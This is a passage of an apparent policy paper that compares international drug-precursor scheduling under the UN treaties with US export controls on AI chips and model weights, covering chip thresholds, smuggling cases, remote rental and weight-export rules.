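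At the meeting that postponed ketamine, the Commission also rejected WHO advice to control GBL and 1,4-butanediol, both of which the body converts into GHB. The WHO's experts considered the risk from abuse "especially serious" and recommended Schedule I. They acknowledged the chemicals' important industrial uses, but their test concerned medical usefulness, and neither chemical had any.

Several governments replied that the car, electronics, aerospace, pharmaceutical and plastics industries had no substitutes for the chemicals, and that the effect on trade would be unacceptable. Schedule I allows no ordinary industrial use, so adopting the recommendation would have caused far more disruption than an Article 12 listing, which leaves lawful trade in place. The Commission rejected the recommendation by consensus. France agreed, but insisted that the chemicals posed a proven risk to public health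 and that governments should control them in other ways.

France's position shows that a government can accept the experts' science and still reject their recommendation. This position fits the wording of the 1971 treaty, which leaves economic factors to the Commission.

The Commission considered 13 substances that day. It listed the ten with no major lawful use and left out the three that had one: ketamine, GBL and 1,4-butanediol. The WHO had opposed control of ketamine but favoured it for the other two, so the results match lawful use more closely than they match the WHO's advice. Thirteen decisions are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that governments hesitate to control a substance their hospitals or factories need, even when experts recommend control.

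### The cannabis vote of December 2020

The 1961 treaty placed cannabis and cannabis resin in both Schedule I and Schedule IV. Schedule IV is the strictest schedule in this treaty, though not in the 1971 one. It contains a few Schedule I drugs that governments regard as particularly harmful and that doctors rarely use.

According to Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, in *WHO's first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis*, no formal WHO review supported that placement. During the 1950s the WHO had urged governments to end the medical use of cannabis, relying on little medical evidence and on sources that included the police of apartheid South Africa. Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz followed the later review as observers for a campaigning organisation and welcomed its conclusions, so their account is likely to be sympathetic. The history still shows a risk of making expert advice binding, because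 a binding WHO opinion in the 1950s would have committed governments to a poorly supported view for decades.

The WHO announced its review in December 2016. Its experts devoted an entire meeting to cannabis, and the WHO sent its recommendations in July 2018 and January 2019. The recommendations also covered THC, the main intoxicating compound in the plant, and cannabidiol (CBD), which is not intoxicating. After several delays, the Commission voted on 2 December 2020.

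| WHO recommendation | Outcome | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty | Accepted | 27–25–1 |
| Add THC to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | Refused | 23–28–2 |
| Remove THC from the 1971 treaty | No vote, because THC had not entered the 1961 treaty | – |
| Add other isomers of THC to the 1961 treaty | No vote, for the same reason | – |
| Remove those isomers from the 1971 treaty | No vote, for the same reason | – |
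| Delete the separate entry for extracts and tinctures of cannabis | Refused | 24–27–2 |
| Add a footnote exempting preparations that are mainly CBD, with no more than 0.2% THC | Refused | 6–43–4 |
| Place certain medicines containing THC in Schedule III of the 1961 treaty | Refused by consensus, without a ballot | – |
| Leave preparations of pure CBD outside the treaties | No vote needed | – |

The accepted change had a modest legal effect. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so governments still had to limit it to medical and scientific purposes. Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz see the decision as largely symbolic but important because it reversed the WHO's old position that cannabis had no place in medicine.

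The cannabis proposal passed only because the 1961 treaty requires a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule of the 1971 and 1988 treaties, its 27 votes would have been nine short. A two-thirds rule makes existing listings hard to remove, even when they are mistakes. If governments had put a precursor in Table I on poor evidence, 18 of them could keep it there by abstaining, even after the Board had recommended removing it.

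Moving THC from the 1971 treaty to the 1961 treaty required two votes under different rules. A simple majority could add it to the 1961 treaty, but removing it from the 1971 treaty would have taken 36 votes. If the Commission had approved the addition but not the removal, THC would have been under both treaties. The first vote failed, so this did not happen, but the risk shows how hard it is to reorganize controls on related substances once they are spread over several treaties.

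Some of these proposals had little to do with science. Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz describe the entry for extracts and tinctures as redundant and expected that deleting it would leave the controls unchanged, yet 27 governments voted to keep it. Whether a list needs a particular entry is a question of legal drafting, on which a panel of pharmacologists has no special authority. An expert body can easily move from scientific findings to drafting advice, so a treaty that makes the findings binding should separate them from the advice.

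### Coca leaf in 2026

Coca leaf, the raw material of cocaine, has also long been in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. In the WHO's first critical review of the leaf in more than 30 years, experts found that chewing it or drinking coca tea did not appear to pose significant risks to public health (WHO, 2026). They still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because people can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine and the cocaine market is growing fast.

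The Commission considered this advice in March 2026 but did not vote, because the WHO had not recommended a change to vote on. The WHO's experts therefore decided the outcome, although governments might well dispute their reasons. The experts saw the danger in what people could make from the leaf, which is an argument about a precursor, and how far that danger outweighs harmless traditional use is partly a political judgement. Under the 1971 or 1988 rules, a government that wanted the leaf removed might at least have argued that the Commission could act without the experts' support.

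### What binds the Commission under Article 12(5)

The United Nations Commentary on the 1988 treaty explains that the Board's assessment of a precursor is determinative in the same way as the WHO's assessment of a psychotropic drug. The Commentary defines neither "scientific matters" nor "any other relevant factors". On the most natural reading, the Board's findings of fact bind the Commission, but its recommendation to list a chemical does not. A member that accepts that traffickers use a solvent may still vote against listing it because its paint industry depends on the solvent, but may not properly do so because it prefers another laboratory's opinion of how the solvent works.

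Some statements in the Board's assessment are more scientific than others. Whether a chemist can turn a substance into fentanyl, and with what yield, is clearly a scientific matter. Figures on seizures and trade are factual, but they come from police and customs, and a government may have better records of its own industry than the Board does. Applying the words "frequently", "serious" and "warrant" takes judgement. So does predicting how a listing would affect lawful users, which depends partly on economics.

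The two procedures treat lawful use differently. Governments had to raise the needs of industry themselves in the GBL case because the WHO's test did not cover those needs. The Board's test for precursors does. If the Board found that a cheaper chemical worked equally well in every industrial process, a government could hardly claim that no alternative existed, though it could still argue that rebuilding its factories would cost too much. Article 12 therefore gives the experts more influence over the economic argument than the 1971 treaty does, but does not let them decide it.

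The ketamine question could also arise over a precursor, because Article 12(4) does not cover the case where the Board finds that a chemical fails the test but a government still wants a vote. By the reasoning that best fits the ketamine case, a finding that nobody could make a drug from the chemical would rule out a listing. There would be more room for disagreement if the Board found that the harm was too small to justify international action, since that depends on a judgement about priorities.

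Nobody checks whether members respect these limits. They normally vote by show of hands and may briefly explain their votes afterwards but do not have to, so a government that privately rejects the Board's scientific assessment can vote no and say nothing. The only appeal is to the Economic and Social Council, which is also made up of governments. Calling the assessment "determinative" therefore restricts what members can openly argue more than how they vote.

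Many members also decide their votes before the session. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2020)814* (2020) records that the European Commission proposed a common EU position on eight substances for the April 2021 session. The EU has no vote, but twelve of its member states then did and were to act jointly. Blocking a listing under the 1971 or 1988 treaty takes 18 votes, so a bloc of twelve needs only six more to block a listing that the experts recommend.

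### Criticism of the Board

In a briefing written before the UN's 2016 special session on drugs, the Transnational Institute and IDPC proposed either removing the Commission's broad discretion to reject WHO advice or making it justify each refusal under published criteria. The second seems better because it would leave the decision with governments but make it harder for them to pass off a commercial objection as a scientific one.

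The briefing also accused the Board of exceeding its mandate. Against the WHO's advice, the Board had recommended controls on essential medicines and on khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. Critics feared a parallel system of national controls on substances that the treaties did not cover. The ketamine dispute gives this concern some support, because China cited the Board's reports when it presented its proposal. But the Board has also respected the WHO's role, since it was among the bodies that asked the WHO to review cannabis. The objection does not apply to precursors, because Article 12 expressly gives their assessment to the Board.

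A more relevant worry about precursors is that the Board can propose a listing and then assess its own proposal, as it did with acetic anhydride. The WHO has the same double role under the earlier treaties. The Board's defence is that it consults outside specialists through its Advisory Expert Group, which it created because it saw a need for expertise like the WHO's. But the group reports to the Board, so the Commission does not get an independent second opinion.

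Some governments that supply the Board's evidence later vote on the result. A government that wanted to protect a local industry could emphasise its lawful needs and report little about diversion. An assessment based on such data may be wrong even if it is legally determinative.

Comments from outside government would help expose such errors. The WHO's experts hold open sessions, where patients, doctors and companies commented on the cannabis review. Hundreds of organisations jointly criticised the preliminary papers, and Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz report that the reviewers corrected most of the faults identified. Article 12 provides for comments only from the parties, so a chemical company has no formal right to be heard except through its government. That mattered little for 4-piperidone, which had hardly any lawful users, but would matter a good deal for a product that thousands of companies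 buy.

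## AI accelerators: lawful demand, smuggling and the licit-use test

Thousands of companies buy accelerators, and no treaty restricts trade in them. The main controls are American export rules, which also cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. The United States introduced these rules for its own security. In the first version (Federal Register, 2022), the Commerce Department argued that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate.

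Breaking these rules does not in itself make the end use a prohibited one. Smuggling to China is good evidence of how accelerators leave lawful channels, but it does little to show that anybody uses them for something governments have jointly agreed to forbid.

### How the United States defines a controlled chip

The drug tables list chemicals by name. A similar table of chips would need a new entry for every product, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines controlled chips by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by length corrects for this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, engineers do the calculation for every length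 of number the chip supports and take the highest result.

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, responded with versions for China that kept the processing power but had slower connections. Officials decided that these chips could train AI models almost as well, and in October 2023 they dropped the connection-speed test.

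They replaced it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing methods fit more computing power into the same area, so density is a rough indicator of how modern a chip is. The Commerce Department could then control less powerful chips without catching old ones. Since 2023, data-centre chips have faced two levels of control:

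- an ordinary export licence, if TPP is at least 4,800, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92;
- a lighter procedure, if TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density between 3.2 and 5.92.

Under the lighter procedure, an exporter to China applies at least 25 days before shipping, which is a little like a pre-export notification sent to the exporter's own government. Gaming chips need at most the lighter procedure, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

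### Chips that fall just below the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Nvidia soon had three new chips for China, of which the H20 was the most important. According to Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs*, the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its logic circuits cover 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

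Those results are far below the thresholds for an ordinary licence and just below those for the lighter procedure. The results for the other two chips that Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists alongside the H20 are also just below the lighter procedure's thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Threshold it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
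| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called this "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia was complying with the law and had real customers for the chips. Makers of designer precursors exploit the list of controlled chemicals in the same way, but their products usually have no lawful buyers.

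The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which takes no account of memory. The chip's TPP is only 15 percent of that of the H100, a leading Nvidia chip that China could not buy. Yet IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the H20 is 20 percent faster at inference (running a finished model). The likely reason is that a chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching the weights from memory, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, against about 3.35 for the H100. TPP was a reasonable measure for training, but a rule against certain uses of finished models would need a different one.

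Fixed thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years, or grows about sevenfold in four years, while memory speed takes more than three years to double. A threshold that caught only the best chips in 2022 would by now catch many mid-range ones, and lawful users would bear most of the extra burden. The Asia Society suggests regular updates and a standing technical advisory process, but the American system has no independent body like the Board to provide one.

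### The worldwide rule and sales to China

In January 2025, at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, with different terms for different groups of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that industry and American allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Foreign governments had no vote on the rule they would have had to live with, which probably weakened their support for it.

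Policy on China has also loosened and tightened. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, if the American government received 25 percent. Until then, officials had refused nearly all applications to export such chips there. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

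The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, has one of about 20,900, so officials seem to have drawn the line around products they had already decided to allow. The conditions are strict:

- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer as a result.
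- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The volume limit resembles the annual estimates of lawful need for ephedrine, but it depends on how many chips American customers buy, not on China's lawful needs.

Although H200 sales to China had been permitted, a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet made any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Officials still presume they will refuse licences for more powerful chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass a law by the end of the year that would keep restrictions on Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, for at least 18 months.

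### Lawful demand

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre business alone had sales of about $115 billion in the financial year to January 2025.

This growth is a problem for any procedure as slow as Article 12's, which took 517 days to list 4-piperidone. In that time, at recent rates, the best chip's performance would roughly double and the computing power sold each quarter would nearly quadruple. The Board's figures on lawful trade would be badly out of date before the Commission's decision took effect.

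Ownership of AI accelerators is concentrated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. The biggest buyers are cloud companies and AI developers, so a board could track most lawful purchases by watching a modest number of firms, as governments do with the manufacturers of medical fentanyl.

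The chips' users are far more varied than their buyers. A cloud company rents the same chips to banks, hospitals, film studios and universities, and few of these customers could say which chip did their work. American officials have had to recognise some of this variety. Their latest rule exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, because officials judge that these systems pose less of a threat.

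Some lawful users could switch to other hardware more easily than others. A company that runs a small model can use a weaker chip, or rent a better one for an hour. A developer of the largest models has no substitute, because ordinary processors would take impossibly long. Supply is already tight, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and the memory they use. A control that delayed deliveries by even a few weeks would be expensive.

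### How many chips are smuggled

The best estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on press reports and other indirect evidence. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would have been worth $4.2 billion, or nearly 4 percent of the Nvidia sales figure above. Even 10,000 would have been about 0.3 percent, a larger share than heroin makers take of the trade in acetic anhydride.

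Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The case involved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and prosecutors alleged that others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The following month, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of 400 A100s, an older chip, through a front company registered as a property business, and put the payments from China at $3.89 million. Officials who deal with precursors also see false labels and front companies.

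On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the chairman, "Computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. The admission carries some weight because it was against his company's interest. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

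The senators mainly wanted to know about Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. McGuire describes how it grew, drawing on reporting by the New York Times. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed heavily and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was nominally Singaporean.

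Investigators have not established whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese owners or how many of its chips, if any, went to China. Huang told the committee that he did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. American export rules do not stop a company from selling chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States, and domestic sales are also the weak point in controls on acetic anhydride.

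A pre-export notification might have helped, because Singapore's authorities would have learned that a company with very little money was about to import an enormous quantity of chips. Such an order stands out, as 30,000 litres of safrole did. But the authorities might not have objected. While a government has every reason to stop a suspicious shipment of a fentanyl precursor, because it does not want a drug laboratory, it may well want a data centre, whoever the final customer is.

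The United States has since tried to change that calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials consider the risk of diversion high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their standing in the American system, while the Board has no comparable sanctions.

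### Renting computing power from abroad

A developer can use an accelerator without possessing it, by sending data and instructions to a data centre in another country and downloading the finished model. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

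For years, it was generally lawful for a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 to rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department said in a 2009 opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The largest models need many thousands of chips, but a smaller cluster can still train a useful model, and a customer willing to wait can rent it for longer. The rule counts linked data centres together,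 which should prevent operators from dividing a large job between neighbouring buildings. It also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Article 12 has no provision for this. The nearest equivalent would be a heroin maker who sent morphine to an aspirin factory and got heroin back, without ever handling acetic anhydride. Border checks and pre-export notifications would be useless against such a service, so the control would have to apply to the factory.

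Data centres would be easier to supervise than that comparison suggests. An operator knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and it can cut off access within minutes, whereas a solvent supplier loses control of the product on delivery. But the operator may not know who ultimately benefits, since a customer can rent through a subsidiary or broker. It also may not know what the chips are computing, because customers have good commercial reasons to keep that private.

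### Uranium, chemical precursors and chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most developed comparison between chips and chemicals. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and also compares the chips with chemical-weapon precursors. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries, coordinates national export controls on those precursors. The paper does not discuss the drug treaties or propose a test based on lawful use.

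Proponents of comparing advanced AI chips to enriched uranium point to three similarities. Both are hard to make, so few suppliers exist. The amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. Proponents cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and track, unlike data or ideas.

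From this the paper derives a system of licences that would record each chip, its recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed any chips they discarded. The paper is mainly concerned with terrorists and small hostile states, and suggests that China, too, would have reason to keep its chips out of their hands.

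Accelerators are closer to acetic anhydride than to enriched uranium in the range of their lawful uses. Enriched uranium has a few kinds of lawful user, nearly all of them already licensed, whereas accelerators are general-purpose machines used for everything from rendering films to recommending shoes. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that AI has uses in virtually every sector, but they give this too little weight. When almost every buyer is innocent, checks mostly delay innocent people, and officials have to find the rare bad order among a great many good ones.

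Across the models companies have built, more computing power goes with better results. This correlation is also weaker support than it looks, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, and distillation lets them borrow from a stronger model. The yield of a given mass of uranium doesn't improve in this way, but a quantity of chips that is safely small this year may be enough for something dangerous a few years later.

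Terrorists do not need to train a model if they can obtain the weights of a capable one. They can run it on a handful of chips, which would be impossible to find in a market of this size. Chip controls are much better suited to preventing enormous training runs, which only states and large companies can attempt.

### What happens to a chip after delivery

A precursor is used up in the reaction, so a drug maker has to keep buying it. When the United States disrupted precursor supplies in 1995, the supply of methamphetamine fell quickly because producers soon ran out of precursors. An accelerator, by contrast, works for years. If governments stopped all deliveries to a company, it could keep training models with the chips it had, and it would only gradually fall behind competitors with newer ones. Chip controls therefore mainly limit growth, and they need to start early because chips sold beforehand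 stay in use.

A second difficulty is that accelerators can be reused. A factory that makes aspirin from acetic anhydride uses the chemical up, so it can't later be turned into heroin. But an accelerator that has been recommending films can be switched to a forbidden training run the same day. Checking the buyer at the time of sale gives regulators little information about how the chip will be used three years later, so the controls would have to continue for as long as it works.

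But the durability of chips also helps investigators. Chips, unlike chemicals, have serial numbers. If police find a diverted chip, the manufacturer can look up the first buyer, and investigators can ask each later seller for its records. Authorities can also recover a smuggled chip, or make its owner account for it, long after the offence.

Accelerators are also easier to control than many drug precursors because they have few producers. Many countries export acetic anhydride, and a competent chemist can make many precursors. Only a few companies design leading accelerators, and they depend on very few factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Ephedrine also had few producers, which made it vulnerable to a cut in supply. But the concentration of the accelerator industry gives the countries that host those companies a great deal of power, which they can use without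 a treaty, as the United States does. They would have to be persuaded that a shared list was better than their own.

### Checking where a chip is

One proposal, which has no chemical counterpart, is that the chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a request and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 600 kilometres away. Measurements from several places narrow down the area. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres and think a change to the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would be enough to add the feature. IFP has also recommended that the government encourage the industry to adopt it.

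The holder of a smuggled chip can delay its reply to make it seem further from the trusted computer, but cannot make it seem closer unless another computer near the trusted one answers for it. To prevent that, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could still have a nearby computer answer, and a smuggler who has the chip in a laboratory has plenty of time to try to extract it.

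An accuracy of tens of kilometres is usually enough to identify the country, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is just across a narrow strait. Owners can also disconnect their chips, so Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that chips should stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised. Foreign buyers might find that hard to accept. Woodward and Rogoyski already consider it a security risk to depend on AI that another government can withdraw, and this feature would extend the risk to equipment the buyer had bought.

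Location checks would have made little difference to remote rental, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre would correctly register as being in Malaysia, whoever was using it. Nvidia has introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling, but Huang's written statement contains no figures on how well it works. Hendrycks and his co-authors offer these features as a supplement to export controls and do not claim perfect security. The features could be useful, since an inspector could start with any chip missing from its declared location.

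### Accelerators under Article 12(4)

Under the current test, accelerators belong in neither table. The Board would have to find that people frequently use them for something illicit, and governments have not agreed on any rule prohibiting a particular use of AI. Even 140,000 smuggled chips a year would not satisfy the test, because it depends on how the chips are used.

If governments agreed to forbid uninspected training runs above a certain size, practically every forbidden run would use accelerators, so the link between input and offence would be stronger than for most chemicals in the tables. It would be harder to show that accelerators were used often in forbidden runs, since there would be no violations when the rule took effect. The International Narcotics Control Board has accepted fewer incidents for more dangerous drugs, and by that reasoning a handful of attempted runs ought to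 be enough to justify scheduling accelerators.

The finding of serious harm would rest mainly on the agreement itself, just as the finding for drugs rests on earlier treaties. By banning uninspected training runs, governments would already have judged them dangerous enough to warrant international action.

Lawful use of AI accelerators is extensive, very important and extremely diverse. This is a strong argument against a ban or a requirement for individual permission, but a weaker one against listing, which would let lawful trade continue, as it does for sulphuric acid and acetone. The burden of listing would also be far smaller if the entry covered only data-centre chips above a performance threshold, and left out gaming chips and older models.

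The question of substitutes is the most finely balanced. A company planning a forbidden training run could use more chips of a weaker type, rent computing power, or use chips it bought before the listing. Weaker chips would cost more and use more electricity, and thousands of them in one place would be hard to hide. Rental is the more serious problem, and a listing would achieve little unless governments also used their domestic powers to require data centres to report very large customers.

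On balance, the case for listing AI accelerators would be good if the forbidden activity were large-scale training, but poor if governments wanted to stop someone from using a finished model to design a pathogen, because that may take only a few chips.

The choice of table depends on whether importing countries should have a right to advance notice. They should for accelerators, because the chips leave a few factories in valuable shipments, a notice could include serial numbers, and much of the known diversion has passed through third countries whose authorities could have investigated the buyer. Data-centre accelerators above the threshold would therefore go in Table I once a training rule existed, although countries that profit from hosting data centres might never ask for the notices.

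## Model weights: an input that can be copied

Running a finished model takes only a few chips, but it requires the weights. A list that covered only accelerators would therefore miss the main input to any misuse of existing models. Unlike acetic anhydride or any other substance in the tables, weights can be handed over without reducing the giver's supply. A developer who sends out its weights still has them, and the recipient can send copies to others.

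Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can transmit in a little over six hours.

### Ingredient or finished product

Weights are a product for the developer who trains them, but other people may use them as a starting material for distillation or for fine-tuning, which is further training for a new purpose. Unlike P-2-P or 4-piperidone, weights can also be used as they are.

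Whether model weights are an input or an illicit product depends on what governments forbid. If they forbid uninspected training runs above a certain size, the weights from such a run are the illicit product, like heroin, and the weights of an older, lawful model are at most an input. If they forbid using any model to design a pathogen, the design is the illicit product and the weights are an input, wherever they came from.

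Drug officials have dealt with a similar problem in the "convertible" substances of the 1961 treaty, which are not drugs but can easily be made into them. Ecgonine, for example, is in Schedule I because a chemist can make cocaine from it. Many substances are convertible in principle, so, according to the United Nations Commentary, the World Health Assembly resolved in 1954 that the WHO should consider whether the ease and yield of the conversion together endanger public health. In doubtful cases the WHO was to treat the substance as convertible.

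Ease of conversion and yield are useful criteria for assessing weights. Conversion is usually easy. A 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that people can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and then distribute the result freely. Yield varies far more. A small model that contains no useful information about pathogens is still useless for designing one once its safeguards are removed. A board should focus mostly on yield, which testers can at least try to measure.

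The presumption about doubtful cases would do a lot of harm if a board applied it to weights, because there is some doubt about what a skilled person could make of almost any general-purpose model. The 1961 treaty also controls a convertible substance as a drug, limiting its use to medical and scientific purposes. A listing under Article 12 of the 1988 convention is much milder, which is a good reason to compare weights with precursors even though weights can be closer to a finished drug.

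### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States was the first country to control the export of model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2025), required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers would need about 8,000 years to perform that many, so only developers with many thousands of chips could reach the threshold.

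Officials would normally have refused a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside a group of 18 close allies. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips under American control, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. In drug terms, BIS listed the derivatives together with the parent substance, which the Commission has been reluctant to do.

*BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that open weights were exempt. The rule stated that its security guidelines did not prevent developers from deliberately publishing weights. It was a little odd that a company could have put its weights on the internet for everyone when it would probably have been refused permission to send them to one hospital outside the allied group.

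The control on closed models also depended on open ones. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was larger, so a stronger open release could free some closed models from control.

BIS answered the substitutes question in Article 12(4) differently from the Board. When traffickers had a substitute for a listed fentanyl precursor, the Board treated that as a reason to list the substitute too, whereas BIS treated a public substitute as a reason to drop the control. Both answers make sense, because governments can still restrict trade in 4-piperidone but cannot recall a published file.

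The exemption had a flaw because BIS counted operations rather than measuring ability. If a developer had published a model that needed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a closed model with the same scores that had used 2 × 10²⁶ would, on a literal reading, have stayed under control, even though anyone could have downloaded a model that performed as well.

Nobody found out how well the rule would work, because the Commerce Department gave up enforcing it two days before companies had to comply. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional audit office, concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, until the bureau deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

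### Cutting off access to a running model

By then the Commerce Department had taken the more drastic step of ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

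An American official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and the power to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which such grounds supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

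The letter was also new in treating remote use of a model as an export. When a customer abroad types a question, the model runs on the developer's computers, so only the answer crosses the border and the weights stay where they are. Treating this as an export contradicted the department's earlier advice on remote use, and a bill to give the department authority over remote access was still before Congress. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

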